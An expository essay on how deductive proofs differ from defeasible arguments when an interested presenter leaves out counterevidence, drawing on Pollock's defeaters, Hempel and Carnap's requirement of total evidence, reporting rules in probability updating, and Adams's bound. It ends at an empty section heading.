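# Deductive proofs, defeasible arguments and the omission of counterevidence

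## What separates a deductive proof from a defeasible argument?

A deductive proof is a chain of steps from stated premises to a conclusion in which no step can lead from truth to falsehood. A defeasible argument also supports its conclusion, but further true information can remove that support. Mathematicians use deductive proofs, while doctors, judges and people judging whether it will rain rely on defeasible arguments. The difference matters most when one party argues and another has to decide. The presenter offers an argument and chooses what goes into it, and the checker, a person or system, must decide whether to accept it. An interested presenter is one who wants the conclusion believed.

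Suppose a presenter with a stake in the outcome makes two claims to a checker. The first is that 4,294,967,297 is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and the presenter names 641 as a factor. The second is that a new drug works, and the presenter cites three clinical trials in which patients on the drug did better than patients on a placebo. The checker divides the number by 641 and gets exactly 6,700,417, then looks up the trials and finds that the presenter described them correctly.

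The presenter may have left out some facts. Perhaps the presenter has a financial stake in the number, tried a thousand wrong factors before 641, and knows an eminent mathematician who thinks the number is prime. None of these facts affects the division. But the presenter may also know of seven more trials in which the drug did no better than the placebo. Those trials would seriously weaken the case for the drug, even though the three favourable trials took place as the presenter said.

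### Validity and weaker support

Every step in deductive reasoning is valid, which means that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The standard example is "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal." Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so "All fish have wings; a trout is a fish; so a trout has wings" is also valid. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true, as they are in the argument about Socrates but not in the one about the trout.

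An inductive argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives this example: each spider so far examined has had eight legs, so all spiders have eight legs. A statistical argument relies on a frequency: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. Many textbooks call both kinds "inductive" and call such an argument strong when its premises make the conclusion likely.

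The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses "defeasible" broadly enough to cover perception. For example, we conclude that a wall is grey because it looks grey, although it may be a white wall in poor light. Some writers use the term only for reasoning from what normally happens, but Pollock's broader sense, which includes inductive and statistical arguments, is the useful one here. The word came into philosophy from the law. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in the late 1940s that conditions outside the standard definition of a contract can defeat the claim that one exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a judge needs defeasible logic because the judge must decide on an incomplete set of facts, those that the two parties present. The legal setting that the word came from therefore already involved presenters with an interest in the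 outcome.

The formal difference shows up when someone adds a premise. Valid inference is monotonic: if a set of premises entails a conclusion, every larger set that contains those premises entails it too. With Γ and Δ for sets of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊨ for "entails":

if Γ ⊨ φ and Γ ⊆ Δ, then Δ ⊨ φ.

In the Socrates argument, his mortality still follows if we add the premise that he was poor or that he drank hemlock. A defeasible conclusion, however, may no longer follow once a premise is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion follows defeasibly when it holds in nearly all the situations that fit the premises, or in the most normal of them. This allows for exceptions, and a new premise, such as a fact the presenter could have included but left out, may show that the present case is one. If Socrates is allergic to olives, we can no longer infer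 that he eats them, even though he is still a Greek and most Greeks still eat olives.

### Three ways to attack an argument

A defeater is information that removes the support a defeasible argument gives its conclusion. Pollock uses a story about swans to distinguish two kinds. An observer sees a number of swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white, but then travels to Australia and sees a black one. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason for denying the conclusion. Rebutting defeaters can themselves be fallible. If the observer had stayed at home and an ornithologist called Herbert had said that not all swans are white, his statement would also have been a rebutting defeater, though a weaker one.

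Now Simon, whom the observer trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. The observer can no longer infer that Herbert's claim is true from the fact that he made it. Pollock calls information of this sort an undercutting defeater. It is not a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident, and it does not cast doubt on whether Herbert made the claim.

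The observer who sees the black swan gives up the generalisation without retracting any observation, because the earlier swans really were white. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a deductive argument, by contrast, must also reject a premise. Checking a defeasible argument therefore takes more than confirming its premises. Defeat can also be reversed. Once Simon has defeated Herbert's objection, the original argument that swans are white stands again, provided nobody has seen a black swan. An interested presenter can therefore use omission to support a bad argument, but also to weaken a good one by reporting Herbert's objection and leaving out what Simon said.

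In the drug example, the seven unfavourable trials rebut the conclusion. The fact that the presenter picked three trials out of ten for their results undercuts the step from "three trials came out well" to "the drug works". Pollock mentions an objection to how someone drew a sample as a case of undercutting. A presenter who hides contrary results usually also hides the selection, and so hides both kinds of defeater.

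An argument can also fail because a premise is false. Formal theories of argument call an attack on a premise undermining. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) lists it beside rebutting and undercutting in an account of ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments and determining which remain undefeated when they conflict. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, held that rebutting and undercutting were enough to describe every case of defeat. Presumably he needed no third kind because he treated nearly every premise as the conclusion of earlier reasoning that ultimately starts from perception, so defeating that reasoning also defeats the premise.

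ASPIC+ separates strict rules, which hold without exception, from defeasible rules, which allow exceptions. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) explains that people can dispute ordinary premises and defeasible rules, but not axioms and strict rules. A proof uses only strict rules, so it can be attacked only at its ordinary premises. It cannot be undercut, because undercutting targets a defeasible rule. It cannot be rebutted either, because evidence against its conclusion becomes evidence against a premise. Suppose we argue that this fish has a tag because it is a trout from this lake and every trout in the lake has a tag. If the fish turns out to have no tag, then either some trout in the lake lacks one or this fish is not a trout from the lake. ASPIC+ builds this in by requiring strict rules to be closed under transposition: if P and Q strictly yield R, then P and not-R must strictly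 yield not-Q.

| Attack | On the argument for the drug | On the proof that 4,294,967,297 is composite |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining (a premise is false) | One of the three trials never took place | 641 does not divide the number; the checker excludes this by dividing |
| Rebutting (a reason against the conclusion) | Seven other trials showed no benefit | Possible only by way of a false premise |
| Undercutting (the link fails) | The presenter picked the three trials for their results | Impossible, since the step is valid |

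A deductive proof can be attacked only by undermining, which means disputing its premises, and a short proof like this one leaves hardly anything to dispute. A proof is less secure if its premises are doubtful, or if it is so long that whoever checks it may make a mistake.

### Two kinds of argument, or two standards?

Some logicians doubt that "deductive" and "inductive" name two kinds of argument. Many textbooks call an argument deductive if the arguer intends the premises to guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if the arguer intends them only to make it probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France". Someone who thinks that champagne comes from the Champagne region by definition would offer this as conclusive, while someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine would offer it as merely likely. By the textbook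 definition, the same argument is then deductive for the first speaker and inductive for the second.

David Hitchcock (1980), in *Deductive and Inductive*, proposed keeping "deductive" and "inductive" as names for standards. We can ask of any argument whether its premises guarantee the conclusion and, if not, whether they make it probable. He noted that bold people overstate the strength of their inferences, timid people understate it, and many arguers have no view on it. He also credited the logician Brian Skyrms with having the idea before him. George Bowles (1994), in *The Deductive/Inductive Distinction*, defended dividing arguments themselves into the two kinds, according to whether someone attributes conclusive support to the premises, rightly or wrongly. Hitchcock's version is more useful for checking an argument from someone with a stake in the conclusion, because three trials do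 not become a proof when the presenter calls them one.

Either way, omitted evidence remains a problem. It would stop being one only on the more radical view of Hitchcock's opponent Perry Weddle, who held that every carefully drawn argument is valid once the arguer hedges the conclusion. On this view, we should conclude only that the drug probably works, and that conclusion follows strictly from the premises.

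Hitchcock's *Deduction, Induction and Conduction* illustrates the difference with an opinion poll. In January 1977 Gallup asked 1,043 Canadians whether their government should negotiate special agreements with Quebec to try to prevent its separation, and 47.4 per cent said yes. If the respondents were a simple random sample, the usual formula supports the conclusion that the true share lay between about 44.4 and 50.4 per cent with 95 per cent probability. (Hitchcock used a different interval, with endpoints invented for the illustration.) Hitchcock then imagined a second poll, taken at the same time by the same method, in which 43.2 per cent said yes. Together the two polls give 45.3 per cent, with a range of roughly 43.2 to 47.4. Someone who has seen both polls, and had no firm opinion beforehand, should give the first range a probability of about 80 per cent. The conclusion that its probability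 is 95 per cent is therefore wrong, even though every premise of the first argument is still true.

Weddle's side can respond in two ways, but neither helps the checker much. It can restate the conclusion as "relative to the first poll, 95 per cent probable". This stays true whatever else turns up, but the checker wanted to know what Canadians thought. Or it can make the argument valid by adding the premise that there is no other relevant information. The worry about omitted evidence then concerns whether that premise is true rather than whether the conclusion follows. Hitchcock objects that no deductive argument can justify such a premise, because no search for further information exhausts the possibilities.

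### Omissions and the rule behind them

That extra premise also separates lying from omitting. A presenter who invents a fourth trial is lying, while one who reports three real trials and leaves out seven others is omitting evidence but has said nothing false. If the checker then asks whether these are all the trials and the second presenter says yes, that presenter has lied. A lie makes a premise false, so a checker can sometimes catch it by looking up each statement, but this will never reveal an omission. To study omission by itself, we assume from here on that everything the presenter asserts is true.

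When a presenter doesn't mention something, what the reader can infer depends on the reporting rule, the presenter's policy for which true facts to disclose and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions databases that record the absence of a flight at a certain time by not listing one. A traveller who knows that the airline lists every flight can infer from a blank at nine o'clock that there is no flight then. If the airline lists only flights with free seats, the blank may instead mean that the flight is full.

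A reporting rule that depends on which way the facts point produces a selection effect, which is a distortion that occurs when a process connected with the conclusion determines what the checker sees. Jay Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, re-examined the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with 60,000 respondents, for the 2024 presidential election. Although the survey's designers had matched the sample to the adult population, Trump voters were slightly less inclined to take part. Chooi put the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Trump at −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. A selection effect can arise without anyone intending it, as it did when these voters didn't answer, but an interested presenter can also create one on purpose.

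The likelihood ratio can be used to measure how much a selection effect weakens evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a trial comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. If a presenter ran one trial and would have reported any result, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A checker who began at even odds that the drug works moves to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

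Suppose the presenter now runs two independent trials and reports one favourable result if there is one. The checker hears the same true sentence, "a trial came out in favour of the drug". The probability of hearing it is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the drug works and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it does not, so the ratio drops to about 2.7 and the checker should be only 73 per cent confident that the drug works. If the presenter runs five trials and still reports only one, the ratio is about 1.5 and the checker's confidence should be 60 per cent, not far from where it began. A checker who does not know how many trials the presenter ran cannot tell which of these figures to use.

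## Why does hidden counterevidence leave a valid proof standing?

For a statistical argument with true premises, there is usually another, also with true premises, that supports the opposite conclusion. Carl Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, illustrated this with a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection. Jones took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. But Jones also belongs to the group made up of himself and the few patients whose infections did not clear up quickly on penicillin. Almost everyone in that group failed to recover quickly, so by the same reasoning, Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly.

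The group is artificial because its definition mentions Jones. Hempel therefore gave another version, which replaces Jones with anyone who has exactly his height, age, weight, blood pressure and so on. Hardly anyone else will match on every measurement, so the group still consists almost entirely of patients who did not recover quickly. A more natural rival is the group of patients infected with a strain that resists penicillin, in which penicillin rarely works. If Jones belongs to that group, a presenter who wants the checker to be optimistic can leave out the strain.

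In another of Hempel's examples, urn 1 holds 99 white balls and one black ball, so a ball drawn from it at random is white with probability 0.99. (The printed text swaps the colours, but Hempel's figures require 99 white balls.) Another 999 urns hold 100 black balls each. An experimenter draws one of 1,000 numbered tickets and then draws a ball from the urn with that number. The probability of drawing a white ball this way is 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099.

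Suppose the ticket is number 1. We can describe what happens next as a draw from urn 1, which makes white practically certain, or as a run of the two-stage experiment, which makes white practically impossible. Both descriptions and both probabilities are true. A presenter who wants the checker to bet on black only has to describe the two-stage experiment and leave out the ticket number.

Hempel argued that the trouble arises for samples of any size, not just when we apply probabilities to single cases. If penicillin works with probability 0.75, we can expect about 75 per cent of a large group of patients to recover. But the same patients also count as a sample from some other experiment in which nearly everyone recovers, and from another in which nobody does.

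### The requirement of total evidence

Part of the puzzle disappears once we see that "almost certain" describes a relation between a conclusion and some premises. Jones's recovery is almost certain relative to one set of premises, and his failure to recover is almost certain relative to another. Deductive arguments can also reach opposite conclusions from different premises. For example:

- All sodium salts turn a flame yellow, and this crystal is a sodium salt, so it will turn a flame yellow.
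- Nothing in this jar turns a flame yellow, and this crystal is from the jar, so it will not turn a flame yellow.

However, the premises of these two arguments cannot all be true, since the crystal would then both turn a flame yellow and not do so. Hempel saw this as the real difference between the two kinds of argument. A checker who knows that the crystal is a sodium salt, and that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow, also knows that every argument for the opposite conclusion has a false premise or an invalid step. The checker knows this without seeing those arguments, so it does not matter whether the presenter hid them.

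With a statistical argument, the checker still has to decide which set of true premises to use. When Hempel noticed the problem in 1945, he wrote to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who replied that it came from violating the "requirement of total evidence", the maxim that we must use all the relevant evidence we have to judge how well a hypothesis is supported. We may leave out evidence that does not change the probability of the hypothesis. In the urn example, someone who knows the ticket number must use 0.99, and someone who does not must use 0.00099. The requirement rules out at least one of any two rival arguments, because the same evidence cannot make both a hypothesis and its negation highly probable.

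The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that Carnap placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, and Hempel likewise treated it as a rule for applying inductive logic, not as part of that logic. The argument from the two-stage experiment contains no logical mistake, since white does have a probability of 0.00099 relative to the argument's premises, but it is a mistake to bet on that figure after seeing the ticket.

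The requirement can be hard to apply. Hempel conceded that nobody had an inductive logic powerful enough to show, in general, that the rest of someone's evidence was irrelevant. He once treated a simpler rule, maximal specificity, as a rough substitute. This is roughly the rule that we should use the narrowest relevant group to which we know the case belongs. Hempel (1968) withdrew the claim that it was a substitute in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* and said that the rule had a different purpose.

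Hempel remarked that a deductive argument meets the requirement automatically, because valid inference is monotonic and so the conclusion keeps a probability of 1 whatever other evidence we add to the premises. Carnap had said that the requirement has "no analogue" in deductive logic. The two views have the same practical consequence, but Hempel's wording makes the two kinds of argument sound more alike. Wesley Salmon thought, in *Statistical Explanation* (1971), that Hempel may have encouraged casual analogies between them by finding that both must meet the requirement. Carnap's wording is the better guide for a checker, who has to look for further evidence when an argument is defeasible but not when it is deductive.

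Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) helps to explain the difference by describing inductive support as partial entailment. The range of a sentence is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. Evidence supports a hypothesis to degree 3/4 if three quarters of the evidence's range, on some way of measuring it, lies inside the hypothesis's range. If the evidence entails the hypothesis, all of the evidence's range lies inside the hypothesis's range, and the degree is 1.

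Learning something new removes states from the range of the evidence. If the whole range was inside the range of the hypothesis, whatever remains is still inside it. But if a quarter of the evidence's range was outside, the new information might leave only that quarter, and the degree of support would fall from 3/4 to 0.

### What a truthful report tells the checker

Carnap's requirement of total evidence covers only the evidence that the checker has. It does not cover seven trials that the presenter has withheld, so a checker can obey it and still be badly mistaken about the drug. But the presenter's choice to report this fact and not some other is also part of the checker's evidence.

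Branden Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, uses playing cards to explain why how we got the evidence matters only for inductive arguments. If we learn that a card is the ace of spades, we can conclude that it is a spade, however it was picked. If we learn only that it is a ten or a jack, this supports the hypothesis that it is a face card, because half of the tens and jacks are face cards, compared with fewer than a quarter of the whole deck. This second inference depends on how the information reached us, so Fitelson requires us to know a correct probability model of the process that produced the evidence. When a presenter supplies the evidence, that process includes the presenter's choice of what to report. Someone who says "it's a ten or a jack" only when the card is a ten has told the truth, but a listener who knows this habit should conclude that the card is not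 a face card.

The choice of what to reveal matters even when the presenter has no interest in the outcome. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes someone who rolls a fair die and then reveals either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. When the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and they pick one at random. If they reveal "{1, 2, 3, 4}", the probability of a 3 is 1/6, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to this statement while a 3 leads to it only half the time. A listener who ignores how the statement was chosen might give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

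We can work out the effect of any such reporting rule. Let e be the fact that the presenter reports, and let H be the hypothesis. Assume that the presenter is truthful, so that the report occurs only when e holds. Let a be the probability that the presenter reports e when e and H are both true, and let b be the probability that the presenter reports e when e is true and H is false. Then

P(H and report) = P(H and e) × a

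P(not-H and report) = P(not-H and e) × b.

Dividing one line by the other gives the odds on H after the report:

odds on H given the report = odds on H given e × a/b.

If a and b are equal, the checker can treat the report as simply learning that e is true. Otherwise, the odds given e are multiplied by a/b. In the die example, the odds on a 3 given {1, 2, 3, 4} are 1 to 3. The probability of the statement is a = 1/2 if the result is 3, and b = 5/6 on average if it is 1, 2 or 4. The odds after the statement are therefore 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5, which is a probability of 1/6.

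Suppose that e entails H. Then e is never true when H is false, so P(not-H and e) = 0. A truthful presenter can never report e when H is false, so the probability of H after the report is 1 under every truthful reporting rule. This holds even if the presenter reports e rarely, only when it suits them, or only after hiding evidence that seems to point the other way.

If e leaves H open, then for any probability we choose, some truthful reporting rule will give H that probability. Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 given e, or odds of 4 to 1, and we want a rule that lowers it to 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If the presenter reports e with probability a when H is true and b when H is false, we need a/b = 1/36. A presenter who knows whether H is true can achieve this by always reporting e when H is false and reporting it one time in 36 when H is true. To raise the odds, the presenter reports e more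 often when H is true than when it is false. The probability becomes exactly 0 if a is zero and exactly 1 if b is zero.

How much damage a presenter can do depends on what they know about H. A presenter who knows nothing about H beyond e cannot make the decision to report depend on H, so a and b will be equal. Only a presenter who knows for certain whether H is true can push the probability all the way to 0 or 1. The checker needs to know more about the reporting rule when the presenter knows more about H.

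### One report under different rules

Suppose there are two independent signals about H. As in the earlier drug trials, each is favourable with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The checker again starts at even odds, and the presenter reports only that the first signal was favourable. Taken alone, this fact gives odds of 4 to 1, so H seems to have a probability of 0.8.

But suppose the presenter's rule is to disclose every favourable signal and withhold unfavourable ones. A checker who knows this rule, and knows that there were two signals, can infer from hearing only about the first that the second was unfavourable. This has probability a = 0.2 if H is true and b = 0.8 if H is false, so a/b = 1/4. The two signals therefore cancel out, giving odds of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and a probability of 0.5 for H.

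Other rules give other answers to exactly the same report:

| Presenter's rule | a | b | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look only at the first signal and report it whatever it shows | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Report one favourable signal, tossing a coin if both are favourable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Report every favourable signal and no others | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Know whether H is true, and report a favourable first signal only if H is false | 0 | 1 | 0 |

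The coin-tossing rule gives the same 73 per cent as the presenter who ran two trials and reported one success.

Under the same rule, the presenter discloses every favourable signal and hides the same unfavourable one from the same checker, but the hypothesis is now "at least one of the two signals was favourable". The report entails this hypothesis, so its probability is 1 and the omission makes no difference.

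### When the checker can ignore the reporting rule

A report can safely be taken at face value under a condition statisticians call coarsening at random, so named because the report describes the world more coarsely than the full truth would. *Updating Probabilities*, by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, states that the probability of making any given report must be the same in every state of the world in which that report is true. This amounts to requiring a = b for every hypothesis about the state of the world, which is stronger than requiring it for a single hypothesis.

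Grünwald and Halpern use the puzzle of the three prisoners to show how easily this condition can fail. Two of the three will die, and each is equally likely to be spared. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names the second. The first prisoner now thinks that either he or the third will be spared, so his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the third is to be spared, the jailer had to name the second, whereas if the first is to be spared, the jailer could have named either. If the jailer would have tossed a coin to choose between them, then a/b = 1/2 and the first prisoner's chance is still 1/3.

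The first prisoner's figure of 1/2 would be right only if the jailer always names the second prisoner when he has a choice. Under that rule, if the jailer names the third prisoner, the first can be sure that he himself will die, so no rule makes the simple calculation right for both answers.

According to Grünwald and Halpern, coarsening at random is guaranteed only when no two possible reports can be true together. If some can, whoever makes the report may have a choice between them, and a presenter with a stake in the conclusion almost always does. Coarsening at random can still hold if the choice does not depend on the facts. For example, someone might pick one of several measuring instruments at random and report its reading.

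The presenter's past reports may not reveal whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of reports is compatible with the condition. They add, however, that some patterns are compatible only if we give zero probability to states of the world that we had considered possible. A checker who is confident that those states are possible can then reject the condition, but only by relying on knowledge from outside the reports.

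None of this matters for a conclusion that the report entails. The person who hears "{1, 2, 3, 4}" can be certain that the result is not a 6, even though they can't tell how likely a 3 is without knowing the reporting rule. Likewise, the first prisoner knows that the second prisoner will die, even though he can't work out his own chances without knowing how the jailer chooses.

### Checking the steps

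So far we have assumed that the presenter is truthful. If the presenter might be lying, a report of a favourable trial could be worthless, because a liar may make the same report whether or not the trial took place. To find out whether it did, the checker has to look outside the argument, in a registry or the hospital's records, and then has to trust those.

A second advantage of a proof is that the checker can go through its steps. Suppose the presenter claims that 643 is a factor of 4,294,967,297. The checker divides and finds a remainder of 572, so the claim is false. If the presenter claims 641 instead, the division leaves no remainder, so the claim is true even if the presenter has lied about everything else. In both cases the checker relies on its own calculation rather than the presenter's honesty.

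This applies only to a proof that the checker can see and follow. "I have a proof that this number is composite" is just another report, which a dishonest presenter might make even if it is false. No omitted fact can make a valid proof invalid, but if the proof is too long for the checker to follow, the checker has to take the presenter's word that it is valid.

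## Can a valid argument still mislead?

Checking every step of a valid argument shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the conclusion is true. In *Philosophical Papers*, the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1962) counted a valid argument as a proof only if the premise differs from the conclusion and the arguer knows the premise to be true rather than merely believing it. A checker can come to know the premise that 4,294,967,297 is divisible by 641 by doing the division, but most premises outside mathematics are only probable.

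### How doubts add up

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises and the checker gives each a probability of 0.95. Each premise looks fairly safe, but together they guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5.

The reason is that whenever the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too. The conclusion therefore cannot be more likely to be false than it is likely that some premise is false. That likelihood, in turn, cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. With premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

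P(not C) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ).

This is Adams's bound, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, although Patrick Suppes proved it first, in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). For the ten premises, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is the worst case, where no two premises are false together. If the premises are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The conclusion may be more probable than that, but the checker would need another reason to think so.

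A valid argument can have highly probable premises and a conclusion that is certainly false. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, as does the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these statements entail that no ticket will win, even though one must. Adams and Levine draw a general lesson from such cases in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If each premise has a probability ε of being false and the conclusion depends on all of them, an argument with 1/ε premises does not guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, twenty premises are enough to remove any guarantee.

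A conclusion is safer if it would still hold when some of its premises are false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" follows from the answers, but a single wrong answer can make it false. "At least 600 of them are Democrats" stays true unless 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong.

If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, we should expect an average of 12.58 wrong answers among the 629. The probability of 30 or more wrong answers is at most 12.58/30, or about 42 per cent, because a higher probability would raise the average above 12.58. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats therefore has a probability of at least 58 per cent. If the errors are independent, the probability is above 99.9 per cent.

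Adams and Levine regard the independence of errors as an inductive assumption, and they call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion is justified only with such an assumption. Omitting evidence can make such an argument misleading even though every step is valid. For example, if the premises are answers to a telephone survey, the callers worked for the Democratic Party, and some people wanted to please them, many answers might be wrong for the same reason. A presenter who doesn't mention who made the calls then hides that the errors are not independent.

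### Searching for premises

A probability of 0.95 may be right for a premise picked at random from a list of plausible claims, but too high for one that a presenter picked because of the conclusion it supports. Suppose five of 100 plausible claims are false, and nobody knows which five. Ten claims drawn at random will include at least one false claim about 42 per cent of the time.

Suppose the presenter wants to argue for a false conclusion. Any valid argument for it must include at least one of the five false claims. The presenter may still be honest and believe all 100 claims. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten claims from 100, so a patient presenter can try many combinations.

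The checker usually doesn't know whether the conclusion is false. Suppose the checker gave the conclusion a probability of 0.1, then heard a valid argument for it from four premises that each seemed to have a probability of 0.95. By Adams's bound, the conclusion should then have a probability of at least 0.8. These figures are inconsistent, so the checker must either raise the probability of the conclusion or lower the probability of at least one premise.

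Whether the checker should revise the probability of the premises or of the conclusion depends partly on how the presenter found the argument. If the presenter started from the premises and reasoned from them without choosing a conclusion in advance, the checker has some reason to raise the probability of the conclusion. But if the presenter could have found an equally plausible argument whether or not the conclusion was true, hearing this one gives the checker no evidence about the conclusion, and its probability should stay at 0.1. The probabilities that each premise is false must then add up to at least 0.9, an average of more than 0.22 per premise, instead of the 0.05 that the checker first assumed.

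The presenter may also know of evidence against a premise. We can make the argument for the drug valid by adding the premise that any drug works if it beats a placebo in three trials. The seven omitted trials then count against that premise.

### Reversing a valid argument

When a valid argument has an incredible conclusion, the checker can reverse it by denying the conclusion and rejecting a premise. The usual form of argument, modus ponens, goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Modus tollens goes from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Both are valid, so two people can agree that A implies B and still draw opposite conclusions. The online essay *One Man’s Modus Ponens* collects examples of this reversal, which philosophers also call a Moorean shift.

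The name comes from Moore's response to philosophical sceptics, who argued that we cannot know that there is a world outside our minds. Moore said he knew he had a hand, and was surer of this than of the sceptics' premises. He could therefore conclude that at least one premise was false, even if he couldn't say which. He gave a similar reply to an argument by Bertrand Russell that relied on four assumptions, saying he was more certain that he knew the object before him was a pencil than he was of any one of the four. By Adams's bound, a weaker claim would have given him enough reason to reject at least one assumption, namely that he was more certain about the pencil than about all four assumptions being true together.

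We cannot tell from an argument's form whether to reverse it. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of which is a proof about fractions. Suppose that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution that is a fraction. Then x² = 2 has a solution p/q, so p² = 2q². But 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so some whole number must be both even and odd. Mathematicians reverse this argument and conclude that no fraction solves x² = 2.

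Now suppose that every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Then x² = −1 has one, and it is neither positive, negative nor zero. Here mathematicians accepted the strange conclusion and gave up the idea that every number is positive, negative or zero. They had reasons from outside the argument for treating this case differently from that of a whole number that is both even and odd. Such a whole number contradicts the rest of arithmetic, whereas imaginary numbers obey consistent rules and are very useful.

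Reversal can also become an excuse for never changing one's mind, because anyone who starts out certain enough can use it to reject any argument. The essay cites Thomas Nagel's account of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compared religious faith to the memory of an innocent person accused on strong evidence. Such a person can reasonably trust memory over the evidence. Nagel pointed out that, by the same reasoning, someone whose faith includes a literal reading of the biblical chronology could dismiss all the evidence that the Earth is older.

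One safeguard is to look for the false premise. Gary Drescher, whom the essay also quotes, distinguishes countering an argument (giving another argument for the opposite conclusion) from invalidating it (finding the premise or step that fails). Moore's reversal counters the sceptic's argument but does not invalidate it. If the checker reverses an argument but finds nothing wrong with its premises after a serious search, the checker should be less confident that the reversal was right.

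In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard also replies to Moore's defenders, many of whom accept that science can overturn common sense but deny that philosophy can. According to special relativity, two events in different places may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, which contradicts the ordinary view that they either happen at the same time or don't. A rival "neo-Lorentzian" theory keeps the ordinary view by adding that there is one objectively correct frame of reference for judging which events are simultaneous. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Most scientists and philosophers prefer relativity because it is simpler.

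But the claim that we should prefer simpler theories is itself philosophical. People who accept relativity for this reason must trust a philosophical premise more than a common-sense belief, so they cannot dismiss the sceptic's argument just because its premises are philosophical. Rinard adds that some of the sceptic's premises look at least as convincing as the preference for simplicity. One is that the appearance of a hand cannot be evidence against being a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat could have exactly the same experience.

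Rinard is right that we cannot dismiss such arguments without examining their premises. However, she assumes that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and Adams's bound shows that it can be weaker. Four premises with a probability of 0.9 each guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.6. The conjunction of the sceptic's premises, and not just each premise, must therefore be more credible than the claim that we have hands.

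### Proving something slightly different

A presenter can also mislead without using a false premise, by proving a statement that only resembles the one the checker cares about. Suppose a town wants to move a 40-tonne electrical transformer across a bridge. The builder models the bridge as a 20-metre beam supported at each end, and proves that the beam can carry 40 tonnes.

The proof concerns the bending moment, a measure of how strongly a load bends the beam. If a load of weight W lies evenly along a beam of length L, the largest bending moment is WL/8. Forty tonnes weigh about 400 kilonewtons, so the largest bending moment is 400 × 20 / 8 = 1,000 kilonewton-metres. The beam can bear 1,500 kilonewton-metres in addition to the moment from its own weight, so the proof is correct.

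The transformer, however, puts nearly all its weight on one part of the bridge. If the whole load rests at the midpoint, the largest bending moment is WL/4, or 2,000 kilonewton-metres, and the bridge fails. The builder proved "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes" only for an evenly spread load, and the claim is false when the load is all at the midpoint.

A bridge that fails under one arrangement of a load will usually hold under many others, so a presenter with a stake in the outcome has many true statements to choose from. Which one the presenter proves can be informative. The calculation for a load at the midpoint is just as short as the one the builder presented, and its result would have been more useful to the town. If the builder knew what the town wanted to move, the town should suspect that the builder left out this calculation because it shows that the bridge would fail.

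Suppose instead that the beam can bear 2,500 kilonewton-metres beyond its own weight, and the builder proves that it can carry the transformer even at the midpoint. This is now the right thing to prove about the model, but the model is an ideal beam made of steel of a certain strength, and the town needs to know about the real bridge. If rust has reduced the real beam's spare capacity by 30 per cent, to 1,750 kilonewton-metres, the bridge will fail under the transformer even though the proof is correct.

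The town therefore also needs the premise that the bridge is close enough to the model. Measurements and inspections can support this premise, but only defeasibly. If the builder withholds an inspection report that mentions the rust, the omission matters as much as the seven missing drug trials did. A similar gap can arise when someone translates an ordinary claim into a formal language to prove it.

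### Arguments from intuition

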